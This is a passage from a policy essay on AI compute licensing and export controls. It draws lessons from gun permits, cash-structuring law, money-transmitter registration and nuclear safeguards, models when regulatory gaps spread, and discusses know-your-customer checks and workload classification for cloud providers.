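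Siegel suggests that permits might work better because applicants usually have to deal with the police in person, and because the police search state records, which show restraining orders and lesser violent crimes that a quick federal check can miss. Permits may also make it easier for honest sellers to comply, since they only have to ask to see one.

This is some support for licensing developers who use large amounts of compute, as well as asking each provider to check its own customers. A provider would then have to confirm that a customer has a licence, rather than judge whether the customer is dangerous. But a private seller who ignores a background check law can also ignore a permit law, and an unregistered compute provider can likewise ignore a licensing rule.

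### Why chips are easier to control than guns, and why they aren't

Any of millions of gun owners can become a private seller. Far fewer people can sell or rent out large amounts of compute, because advanced AI chips are expensive and come from a few companies. A government could reach most of these potential suppliers through Nvidia's customer list.

People can also make guns themselves. Fletcher, Azrael and Miller (2026), in *Privately made firearm in the US*, estimate from a national survey that American adults own about 10.1 million such guns, mostly assembled from kits. Nobody can build an H100 at home, so a rule on chip sales doesn't have to deal with a large supply from hobbyists. Chip sellers would probably comply more than private gun sellers, whose compliance is low.

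A gun buyer has to take the gun home, but someone who wants compute can rent it from another continent. A state or country that closes its own exemption may therefore achieve little if a provider elsewhere keeps renting it out.

The problem of reluctant enforcers applies almost unchanged to compute licensing. Washington's police declined to arrest people who broke the gun law in public. The Commerce Department, which has to apply the November 2026 rule on remote access but didn't write it, may be reluctant too. A government can close an exemption by changing the text, but nobody can tell from the text whether the agency in charge will enforce it.

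### Cash deposits below $10,000

Since the early 1970s, American banks have had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the government. The rule comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and is meant to help investigators trace criminal money. The transaction needs no permission, so the rule is more like the laws that require developers to disclose large training runs than like a licence.

Someone with $50,000 in cash can avoid the report by making six deposits of less than $10,000. To prevent this, banks must add up all the cash that they know one person has brought in on a single day. This rule doesn't catch deposits made at several banks or on different days, so in 1986 Congress made structuring, which means splitting transactions to evade the report, a separate crime. It is a crime even if the money is legal and each deposit would be legal on its own.

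Purpose is hard to prove, as the case of Waldemar Ratzlaf showed. He brought $100,000 in cash to a Reno casino to pay part of a $160,000 debt. After the casino told him it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, he went to several banks and bought a cheque for less than that amount at each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew it was illegal to split up the cash to avoid the report. Congress changed the law within months, and prosecutors now need to prove only that someone meant to avoid the report.

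The offence also caught many people who had nothing else to hide. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of cases in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had seized money over suspected structuring, and found that the money had come from a legal source in about nine out of ten. A shop that deposits $9,000 in cash takings every day will produce a suspicious pattern without intending to. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to cases where the IRS has evidence that the money came from a crime or that the owner was hiding one.

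A compute law could copy both parts of this. The November 2026 rule already counts linked data centres together, but a provider may not know what its customer rents elsewhere. The customer does know, so the law could also make it an offence for customers to split a training run to stay below a threshold.

The pieces of a training run are also easier to link than cash deposits. Chips at different sites have to exchange data repeatedly while they work on the same model, which leaves records of network traffic, and someone has to assemble the finished model. Developers would still often split runs for innocent reasons, either to get a better price or because no single provider has enough free chips. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, this problem would affect only a few large companies, which can afford lawyers, but with a limit of 16 chips it could affect university laboratories.

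Inflation has made the $10,000 cash reporting threshold much stricter without any vote in Congress. In the early 1970s, that sum bought what about $75,000 buys today, so the rule now covers many ordinary transactions. A fixed compute threshold instead becomes looser as algorithms improve, so a regulator who neglects it ends up with too few reports rather than too many.

### Unregistered money-transfer businesses

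Non-bank businesses that send money for customers must register with the US Treasury, and most states also require a licence. Running one without the necessary licence or registration is a federal crime.

Even so, the Treasury struggled for years to find out who should have registered. In the mid-2000s it estimated that the country had roughly 200,000 money-service businesses, a category that also includes cheque cashers and currency exchanges. Perhaps one in eight had registered. Many of the others were shops acting as agents for a large company such as Western Union, and agents didn't have to register separately. Officials couldn't easily tell how many of the unregistered businesses were breaking the law and how many were exempt.

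A compute regulator could easily end up in the same position. Small marketplaces often rent out chips that belong to someone else, so a rule has to specify whether the marketplace, the chips' owner or both must register. If the rule exempts one group, the regulator also needs a list of its members, or it won't know whom to look for.

People who run unlicensed businesses can move abroad after they are caught, as Arthur Budovsky did. In 2006 a New York court convicted him of running a money-transfer business without a licence. He moved to Costa Rica and ran Liberty Reserve, an online payment service that by 2013 had more than a million users, about 200,000 of them in the United States. American prosecutors shut it down that year with the help of other countries and accused it of laundering more than $6 billion. Budovsky later pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and was sentenced to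 20 years in prison.

Punishing Budovsky the first time moved his business abroad, where it grew much larger and still served American customers. A compute provider can also serve customers from another country, as those in Malaysia have done for Chinese companies. But Budovsky needed little more than some servers and a website. A provider big enough to matter for training needs thousands of chips, a building with a large electricity supply, and new chips every few years to stay competitive. Moving abroad won't help it if Nvidia refuses to supply those chips.

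### Countries with very little nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the reports and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Most countries have little to inspect, so in 1974 the IAEA introduced the "small quantities protocol" to spare them and itself unnecessary work. The protocol suspends most of the detailed safeguards for a country that has little or no nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility.

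Under the protocol, a country can have no more than one kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent in some other materials, while the IAEA assumes that a bomb takes about eight kilograms. The protocol's limits on amount therefore left a reasonable margin.

The weakness of the 1974 small quantities protocol was that the IAEA couldn't tell whether a country was really below the limit. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022) explain in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* that the 1974 text suspended both the country's duty to provide an initial report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to inspect. In practice, the IAEA granted the exemption unless it had information casting doubt on the country's claim, but the exemption also removed the IAEA's best ways of getting such information.

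A country with the protocol could also have nearly finished a reactor before it had to tell anyone. It only had to give six months' notice before bringing in nuclear material, according to the Arms Control Association. Other countries had to hand over a facility's design as soon as they decided to build it.

In 2005 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed either ending the protocol altogether or rewriting it. By then 76 countries had one in force. The IAEA's governing board agreed that it was a weakness in the system, but chose to keep it with a stricter text. *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), an IAEA document, sets out the changes:

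- A country that has a nuclear facility, or has decided to build one, no longer qualifies.
- A country that does qualify must report what nuclear material it has, and must tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a facility.
- The IAEA can carry out inspections.

Exempt countries still have much less to do than others. For instance, they can combine several kinds of report into a single annual one. The 2005 revision kept the quantity limits but changed who could check compliance with them.

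Mayhew (2023) calls the IAEA's change a "proactive" step. No exempt country had been caught building a bomb, whereas the IAEA adopted stronger inspection powers in 1997 after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. But Iraq had already shown that a government's own declarations could leave out the most important activities. The effect of the change hasn't been measured, because nobody can compare how much cheating took place before and after it. Under the old protocol, it would have been hard to find out if an exempt country had hidden a few kilograms of plutonium in the 1980s.

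Rewriting the text didn't change agreements countries had already signed. The board could refuse to approve new protocols in the old form, but each existing holder had to agree to an amendment. In 2022, Mayhew and Pirnavskaia were still explaining to governments why they should amend their protocols. Saudi Arabia, which was building a small research reactor, didn't announce until 2023 that it would give up its old protocol.

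### An annual report for small holders of compute

The nuclear example supports requiring actors that don't need a compute licence to still report what compute they have and let someone check. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small buyers required little more than the reporting.

Early notice would be even more useful. A company planning a data centre for 100,000 chips must arrange land, a building and a grid connection long before the chips arrive. If it had to notify the regulator when it decided to build, the regulator would have time to decide on the licence before the company spent most of the money. A government should also put any power to revise an exemption into the original rule, because an exemption granted by contract or treaty may otherwise last for decades.

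Inspectors could find a large cluster much as they can find a reactor. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, and a grid operator will notice that. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home chargers for electric cars draw. Power consumption therefore helps a regulator very little in checking whether an actor claiming to be small has 16 chips or 100.

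The IAEA could leave its limits unchanged for half a century because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics. A limit on chips would need regular updates, since better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability threefold every year.

Finally, a country has to possess nuclear material to make a weapon from it, whereas a company can train a model on chips it rents abroad. Suppose there were a small quantities protocol for compute, and a country with 200 chips signed it. Inspectors could visit every data centre on its territory and confirm the number while a company there trained a model on 20,000 chips in a neighbouring country. The inspectors would find out only if the protocol also covered what the country's companies rent abroad, or if the neighbour reported who was using its chips.

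## What decides whether a gap stays small or spreads?

No country that the IAEA exempted from nuclear inspections was ever caught building a bomb. By contrast, renting restricted chips abroad grew from deals for a few thousand chips to a lease on 100,000 in under three years. Some simple models from the economics of crime help explain why one gap stays small and another spreads. The numbers in these models are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic, except where the text names a source.

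### When does evasion pay?

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that people decide whether to break a law much as they decide whether to make an investment. In the simplest version of his model, evasion pays when:

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a smuggler buys a server for $3 million and resells it in China for 1.5 to 2 times as much, the markup Epoch AI reports for smuggled chips. The gain is $1.5 million to $3 million. If one smuggler in four gets caught, about the rate Epoch AI assumes, the penalty has to exceed $6 million to $12 million to make smuggling unprofitable on average. If only one in ten gets caught, it has to exceed $15 million to $30 million.

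*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) gives the maximum fine for an export violation as twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. With a one-in-four chance of detection, even the maximum fine costs an evader only half the transaction's value on average. Suppose a smuggler buys a server for $3 million and resells it for $6 million. If BIS bases the fine on the original price, the maximum is $6 million, half of what it would take to deter the smuggler. If it uses the resale price, the maximum is $12 million and the smuggler just breaks even on average.

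Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, wants Congress to consider higher fines. He compares the current limit with the $1.2 million that arms exporters can face for each unlawful transaction. The difference matters mainly for small shipments, because current fines can already reach twice the value of the goods, or $6 million for a $3 million server.

Evaders also risk more than a fine. BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, and a company that depends on Nvidia's next generation of chips may fear losing its supply more than any fine. But punishment is slow, and it doesn't always follow detection. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found that BIS had closed only seven of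 the 290 cases it opened over exports to Russia and Belarus during the audit period. Cases usually take four to five years to investigate and close, according to the audit, and several generations of AI models come out in that time. If half of the evaders who get caught are never punished, the penalty has to double to deter as much.

Someone who uses an exemption faces no penalty, but inconvenience limits its use. Users may have to carry data to Malaysia in a suitcase, for example, or rely on a provider who may cancel the lease. Becker's condition still works if this inconvenience replaces the expected penalty. The inconvenience probably decreases as more people use the exemption, because brokers, standard contracts and purpose-built data centres appear.

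### When rivals use the gap too

In a competitive market, a company's gain from evasion depends on what its rivals do. A company that obeys the rule loses little if none of its rivals use unlicensed compute, but if most of them do, they can train larger models sooner, and a company that waits for a licence loses customers.

Suppose a company gains 2 + 6s million dollars from using the gap, where s is the share of its rivals that already use it, and the expected penalty is $5 million. If a fifth of its rivals use the gap, the gain is $3.2 million, so companies using it would do better to stop, and its use shrinks. If four fifths use it, the gain is $6.8 million, and companies that still comply would do better to use it too. The tipping point is one half, where the gain equals the expected penalty. Two countries with identical laws and penalties could therefore end up with almost full compliance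 in one and almost none in the other, depending on how many companies were already evading when enforcement began.

Raising the expected penalty from 5 to 6.5 raises the tipping point, the share of rivals that must use the gap before it spreads, from half to three quarters. Above 8, the gap can't spread, because a company would lose by using it even if all its rivals did. Below 2, it spreads from the first user.

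The most important number in the formula is the 6, which measures how much a company suffers when its rivals evade the rule. That harm is probably large among developers who sell similar models to the same customers, and close to zero for a hospital that trains a model to read its own scans. A regulator should therefore worry about the share of leading developers who use a gap, and much less about the share of all compute users who do.

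Competition has the opposite effect on people who sell unlicensed compute. Each new smuggler adds to the supply of restricted chips in China and pushes the resale price down. If that price fell to 1.2 times the original, the gain on a $3 million server would be only $600,000, and at a one-in-four chance of detection a $2.4 million penalty would be enough to deter smuggling. Smuggling may therefore level off without new enforcement. But this would happen because developers could already get the chips cheaply, so it would not be a success for the regulator.

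### When there are too few inspectors

Each additional violator also slightly lowers the others' chance of being detected, because an agency with a set number of investigators can handle only so many cases a year.

Suppose there are 400 companies, the agency can pursue 50 violators a year, and the penalty is 20. With 200 violators, each has a 25 percent chance of being caught, and the expected penalty is 5, as before. The table compares a constant 25 percent chance with a constant 50 cases, in millions of dollars:

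| Share of companies using the gap | Gain | Expected penalty at 25% detection | Expected penalty at 50 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 5 | 20 |
| 40% | 4.4 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 7.4 | 5 | 2.8 |

The tipping point is still at 50 percent, but the incentives on either side of it are stronger. When few companies evade, the agency catches all of them. Once more than half evade, each additional evader lowers the expected penalty and raises the gain from evading. If all 400 evaded, the gain would be 8 and the expected penalty 2.5, and the agency would have to raise the penalty from 20 to more than 64 to reverse the trend. Doubling its capacity to 100 cases beforehand would have moved the tipping point to about 76 percent.

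In *When Brute Force Fails* (2009), the crime policy scholar Mark Kleiman proposed a cheaper solution, which is to concentrate enforcement on a few offenders at a time. In this example, the agency could name 50 of the 400 companies and promise to investigate every one. Each would comply, because evading would bring a gain of 8 but a guaranteed penalty of 20. As long as the threat stayed credible, those companies would need little further attention, and the agency could turn to the next 50. After a little more than four rounds, fewer than half of the companies would still be evading, and they would find it unprofitable to continue.

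Kleiman's approach depends on knowing who the likely offenders are, which is realistic for a few dozen large cloud companies but not for hundreds of small marketplaces that never registered. It also depends on the agency keeping its promise. When police in Washington State announced that they wouldn't arrest people for selling guns without a background check, they told every seller that the expected penalty was close to zero.

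### What BIS has to work with

Peters describes something like the capacity model when he tells Congress that "violators exploit our limited numbers by increasing their diversion activities". He was asking for money at the time, but the figures support him. The table combines his budget for 2025 with the later figures in Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony by the head of BIS:

| Fiscal year | Enforcement budget | Positions | Enforcement officials abroad |
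|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $87 million | – | – |
| 2026 | $122 million | 299 | 25 |
| 2027 (requested) | $301 million | 669 | 65 |

The budget for 2026 is about a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. Kessler says that officials have more cases and leads than they can handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Some people in funded positions do not investigate. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), a partisan outlet's summary of reporting by The Atlantic, says that there are fewer than 200 special agents and that three or four at a time had been guarding the Commerce Secretary. The department acknowledged the temporary assignments and cited threats against him.

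BIS checks what happens to exported goods mostly by visiting the buyer. It completed 1,840 such checks in 73 countries in 2025, Mondaq reports, and all but 54 came after the goods had shipped. Officers stationed at embassies did 88 percent of them, and their workload is heavy. Over the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, BIS had 11 of these officers and recorded 2,988 checks. If the officers did the same share then, each averaged about 120 a year.

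The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong over five years, against 9.35 million exports. That is about one check per 14,600 exports, but the ratio makes BIS look worse than it is. In its reply to the earlier audit, BIS objected that most exports fall outside its jurisdiction and that many of the others, such as farm goods, pose little risk. Neither audit reports the share of AI server shipments that BIS checks, which would matter most here.

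Both audits found serious problems with the checks. Of the 642 checks for China and Hong Kong, 99 were still open in BIS's computer system, including 23 that nobody had ever carried out. BIS managers learned this from the auditors. The 23 involved goods worth only $1.75 million in total, less than the price of one expensive server, so they are more troubling as a sign of poor management than as a loss of control.

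How BIS chose which shipments to check may matter more. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who selected checks related to Russia and Belarus. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, and none had carried out a risk assessment. One looked at shipments from the previous year, while another went back five years. Only 38 of the 676 checks showed signs of a violation. In its reply, BIS said that almost 20 percent of the checks had a result other than "favorable", which it considers evidence that they work, but most of those were visits that the officer couldn't complete, for example because the company couldn't be found.

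Penalties have grown much faster than staff. BIS counts $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. But a $95 million fine on the software company Cadence Design Systems made up almost nine tenths of the civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year. The other 52 administrative cases averaged about $250,000. Some were surely minor, but a fine of that size is a poor deterrent to a smuggler who can make $1.5 million on one server.

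More money won't help if the agency doesn't use its powers. In November 2026 CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* quoted former officials who said they had been unable to add anyone to the Entity List. The Federal Register shows no additions between 9 October 2025 and the time of the article, the first year-long gap since 2008. One of the officials also said that enforcement officers found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia and their superiors did nothing. These sources are anonymous and may have grievances, but the gap in additions is on the public record.

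BIS added Megaspeed to the list about a week later, roughly two years after opening its investigation. BIS had asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A trade expert quoted by The Atlantic thinks the wording of the restrictions could still leave Megaspeed with access to many types of AI chips.

The bureau's duties are also growing. The November 2026 rule requires licences for more destinations, including the United Arab Emirates, and for some chips from designers that BIS hasn't approved, as Holland & Knight explain. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016 and now works out its staffing needs one budget at a time. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that training and outreach for exporters have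 slowed, which will probably lead more of them to break the rules unknowingly.

### How much activity simply moves?

A rule can deter everyone it covers and still achieve little if the same activity reappears outside it. Climate economists face this problem when a carbon tax closes a steelworks in one country and a steelworks in another country makes up the lost output. They call it leakage and divide the rise in emissions outside the taxed area by the fall inside it. The equivalent for compute is:

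displacement = rise in unlicensed activity ÷ fall in licensed activity

If a rule reduces licensed compute by 100,000 chips and causes unlicensed compute to rise by 30,000, displacement is 30 percent and total compute falls by 70,000 chips. At 100 percent displacement, total compute stays the same.

Washington's restriction of the H20 chip in April 2025 ended lawful sales of about 45,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, and smugglers reportedly brought in about 44,000 over the next three months. It is hard to tell how much of that smuggling the restriction caused. Displacement was 98 percent if the restriction caused all of it, but 49 percent if half would have happened anyway.

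The ratio also treats all chips alike. At 40 percent utilisation, 30,000 displaced H100s in one data centre could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. If they were spread over 300 unconnected sites, each site would need 80 years to do the same. For a regulator who wants to prevent very large training runs, 30 percent displacement could be disastrous in the first case and almost irrelevant in the second.

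### Could another country supply the chips?

Countries outside a licensing scheme can attract displaced activity only if they have chips. Almost all advanced AI chips depend on American designs and Taiwanese factories, so the main alternative is Chinese production, led by Huawei.

*AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, while the United States will make 6.89 million. A B300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so Huawei's output would equal roughly 160,000 to 400,000 H100s.

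If the November rule stopped Chinese companies from renting any compute abroad, they would lose about a million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's entire 2026 output would replace between a sixth and two fifths of that. Even this overstates the displacement, because Huawei would have made most of those chips anyway and can't easily make many more because of the rule. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that fewer than half of the chips from Huawei's Chinese manufacturer worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Part of Huawei's past supply also came through a gap in the controls. TSMC is estimated to have made more than two million processor dies that ended up with Huawei's shell companies.

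Developers can benefit from Huawei chips without training on them. Blablová and Rahman note that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips to run models and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Each Huawei chip used to run models can free an Nvidia chip for a large training run, so the poor software for Huawei's chips protects against displacement less than it might seem.

Sources disagree on whether China is catching up. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about three times as fast as the best Chinese one, down from more than ten times in 2018. Feith, who argues for stricter controls, cites a more recent comparison in which Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The figures compare different chips at different dates, but both sources expect China to remain behind for years.

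The long-run effect is less certain, because a ban on American chips may help Chinese chipmakers improve, as Nvidia argues. Feith replies that China would have built its own chip industry anyway, since it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls. He may be right, but how quickly China builds that industry depends partly on two allies, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies still sell China chipmaking equipment that American companies are barred from selling.

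### Would researchers leave?

A compute licence doesn't stop researchers from moving to a country outside the scheme. Leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, according to estimates quoted by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, and perhaps only a few hundred of them are critical to progress. One member of the team guesses that if the top 500 stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. He admits that these are gut estimates. If they are even roughly right, a country outside the scheme could gain a lot by recruiting a few dozen people.

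Researchers wouldn't need many chips to begin improving algorithms. MIRI cites early research in which about two thirds of recent algorithmic advances took less computing power than 16 H100s provide. So a country with no large data centres could still host work that makes everyone's chips more productive, including chips in exempt clusters elsewhere. Testing such ideas at scale takes far more compute, which limits what a small laboratory can do alone.

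MIRI would make it illegal for people from member countries to assist banned research anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to work on safer topics. Both measures suit a treaty to halt superintelligence better than an ordinary licensing law, under which most AI research would remain legal. MIRI gives no evidence on how many researchers would move. Most would have to leave behind their colleagues and often much better hardware, so a licence that only delays projects by a few months is unlikely to drive many of them away.

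### What if other countries retaliate?

A country outside the scheme can also put pressure on the government that runs it. In 2025, BIS extended its controls to businesses at least half owned by a blacklisted company. Feith recounts that the US shelved this Affiliates Rule after China threatened retaliation, so blacklisted companies can again buy through unlisted subsidiaries.

China controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing, Tan notes, and the American defence industry depends on those magnets, which gives China considerable leverage. Washington left open the gap created by the Affiliates Rule's suspension because it judged the consequences of closing it too serious, not because of detection rates or the number of inspectors. It could reach the same conclusion about the rule on remote access.

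### Can a few outsiders unravel an agreement?

Critics of MIRI's draft treaty object that countries which refuse to sign would keep developing AI. The MIRI Technical Governance Team takes this objection seriously and adds three more problems. Members could secretly move research to non-members. Companies in non-member countries could sell AI services more cheaply because they wouldn't have to pay for compliance, so their competitors in countries still deciding whether to join would lobby against joining. The fewer countries join, the more each member must spend on monitoring the rest, which is hardest on small economies.

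The competition model applies to countries as well as companies, and staying out of an agreement becomes more attractive as more countries stay out. MIRI's proposals are meant to bring in enough members to pass the tipping point. Members would share access to computing clusters, and wealthier ones would pay much of the cost of monitoring. Non-members would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services.

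MIRI argues that a partial agreement could hold if its members included the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands, because no one outside it could then build advanced chips, and the chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out. But China is not a partner in existing American licensing. The United States can deny chips to a data centre in Malaysia that breaks the rules, but not to one in China that uses Huawei's. MIRI's argument therefore gives the United States more reason for confidence about small countries that refuse to cooperate than about China.

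Even if the rules covered everyone, some chips would escape monitoring. A MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain unmonitored, and thinks this is likely too few to be a major concern. But 10,000 H100s in one place could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. The guess is reassuring only if the missing chips are scattered or their owners believe they will be caught and severely punished.

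A commenter on the same post worried that drug cartels could buy up chips that a treaty had made useless. The MIRI Technical Governance Team answered that chips would keep their value, because owners could still use them legally under supervision. This reasoning holds for licensing in general, since owners who have a profitable lawful use for their chips have less reason to sell them to someone who will break the rules.

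### The case for leaving small sites alone

An exemption can strengthen control if it frees inspectors to visit the sites that matter. Suppose a country has 20 large data centres with 50,000 chips each and 2,000 small ones with 200 chips each. Its inspectors can make 400 visits a year, and each visit has a 30 percent chance of uncovering a forbidden training run.

If inspectors treat all sites equally, each site has about a 20 percent chance of a visit in any year, and they have about a 6 percent chance of discovering a forbidden run at a large site. If the law exempts small sites, inspectors can visit every large one 20 times, and the chance of discovery rises to 99.9 percent. This exempts 400,000 of the country's 1.4 million chips, or 29 percent, but a small site would need about 40 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The exemption is clearly an improvement for a regulator who wants to prevent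 only the largest runs.

An even better plan would reserve 40 visits for small sites chosen at random. Each large site would then get 18 visits, which lowers the chance of discovery there only to 99.8 percent. The reserved visits would cover 2 percent of the small sites each year and might reveal an owner who has registered as small and installed 5,000 chips, or a group of sites that work together. Fifty small sites with a fast enough connection could reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten months. A 2 percent chance of a visit is much better than none, but it is a weak deterrent because the penalty would have to be 50 times the gain even if every visit uncovered the offence.

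Exempting small sites reduces paperwork. A sensible agency that licensed all 2,020 sites would still send most of its inspectors to the largest 20, but 2,000 small applications would occupy staff who could be examining the 20 large ones. Agencies also don't always choose sensibly. Specialists at BIS had no common method for choosing shipments, and they might have done better if the law had specified where to look. Tan suggests a similar approach for cloud services, in which BIS would scrutinise only licence applications for clusters large enough to train frontier-scale models.

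The case for exempting small sites depends on those sites staying small and separate. It weakens as algorithms improve, and it fails if the aim is to prevent every dangerous use of AI.

### Signs that a gap will spread

Most of the conditions in these models leave some evidence that a government, and sometimes an outsider, can check:

- What unlicensed compute costs. A high premium over the lawful price means that evasion is still profitable but also that chips are still scarce. If the premium disappears while trade records show large shipments, the gap has probably spread.
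- How many leading developers use the gap. If it is two out of ten, enforcement can probably still reverse the trend. If it is seven, the other three have a strong reason to follow.
- What evaders really pay, and when. The legal maximum matters less than the average penalty as a share of the profit, and the number of years between offence and punishment.
- How often inspectors visit each site above the threshold, and how many planned visits never take place. A growing backlog means that each violator is getting safer.
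- Whether the agency acts on what it finds. Additions to a public blacklist are easy to count, although a long gap could also mean that there was nobody to add.
- How much compute appears just outside the scheme after a rule changes, compared with the trend before it.
- How many chips one customer can combine from exempt sites, and how long a run of the prohibited size would take on them.
- Whether countries outside the scheme can replace their chips without help from countries inside it. Malaysia can't. China can replace some of them, and its annual production shows how many.

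## How could unlicensed compute providers be brought in?

A government can bring unlicensed compute providers into its scheme by putting duties on the providers, putting duties on the companies that supply chips, or having licences built into the chips. Duties on providers need the least new technology, but a provider that never registered will ignore them. The other two approaches can reach that provider because it still has to get its chips from somewhere.

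### Checking customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that American compute providers be required to establish who their customers are, as banks are. A provider would check a customer only once the customer's total use approached the compute used to train the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4. It would then record the customer's legal identity, its directors, the people who own or control it, and what it wants the compute for. The provider would also report high-risk customers to the government. A customer might be high-risk because it is on the Entity List, the source of its money is unclear, or it exchanges large amounts of data with a country of concern.

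Providers can apply such a threshold easily because they bill by the hour and know which chips they rent out. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Rahman's estimate for GPT-4, and a customer runs 5,000 rented H100s at 40 percent utilisation. The warnings would come after about 61 and 98 days, and the customer would cross the threshold after about 123. If the customer hadn't passed the checks by then, the provider would cut it off.

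In practice, the provider would usually know much sooner. Renting on this scale costs tens of millions of dollars, so customers negotiate with sales staff and reserve chips in advance. Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. The count overstates the size of individual models because it includes experiments, which can bring a developer's total to two to four times the compute used in the final training run. Providers would therefore check some customers who never train a model above the threshold, which seems a minor drawback.

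When Egan and Heim wrote, American cloud providers did not have to verify who was renting advanced chips. They opposed a ban on Chinese customers, partly because a provider can switch off rented compute at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. They wanted the government to first find out who was renting and then restrict particular customers.

A customer can evade the checks by splitting its work among providers. If four providers each supply 30 percent of the threshold, none of them reaches the first warning, although the customer has 120 percent of the threshold in total. To notice this, providers would have to compare customer lists, which antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim propose official guidance on what the law allows. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the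 rest of their lists.

That works only if the customer uses the same identity everywhere, and shell companies make it easy to use several. In 2023 Egan and Heim could point to a new federal register that would require companies to disclose their owners from January 2024. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the register now does little to help identify who owns an American shell company.

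Providers also have to check their customers. American banks largely neglected their duty to report cash transactions for more than a decade, and regulators didn't enforce it. Reports rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Cloud companies are easier to supervise because there are fewer of them, but a provider that has never registered has even less reason to check its customers than those banks had to report transactions.

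### What a provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, would give compute providers four roles. A provider would protect its customers' models from theft, keep records of who used how much compute, verify what customers declare, and cut off those who break the rules. Verification is the hardest of these, because providers promise not to look at their customers' code or data. They do have plenty of other information:

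| Type of record | Examples | Do providers already have it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, bank card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Whole cluster | Power use, traffic between computers | Yes | Partly, by running the job less efficiently |
| Single computers | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, by running the job less efficiently |
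| The job itself | Code, training data | No | – |

A provider can use billing records alone to estimate the most computation a customer could have performed. Suppose a customer rented 5,000 H100s for 100 days. Even running constantly at full speed with 8-bit numbers, the chips would have performed at most 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too little on its own to train a model above California's threshold of 10^26. At 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, they would have performed 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the provider would have good reason to ask what the customer was doing.

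A customer's bill can be the same for one large training run, twenty small ones, or a chatbot that serves millions of people. Telling these apart is called workload classification. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to have a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips would work at a nearly constant rate and exchange data with one another in regular ways, but send little to the outside world. A chatbot, by contrast, constantly receives questions and sends answers.

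Software can learn such patterns. Researchers trained a classifier on more than 3,000 jobs, and it told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that results like this may not carry over to commercial data centres, because the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware.

Even 95 percent accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs that it must report, and its software classifies both kinds of job correctly 95 percent of the time. The software would flag 19 of the 20 training runs, but also 49 other jobs, so more than two thirds of the provider's reports would be false alarms. Heim and colleagues therefore want customers to declare what they are running. The software would check those declarations, and the provider's staff would follow up unclear cases before anyone reported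 them.

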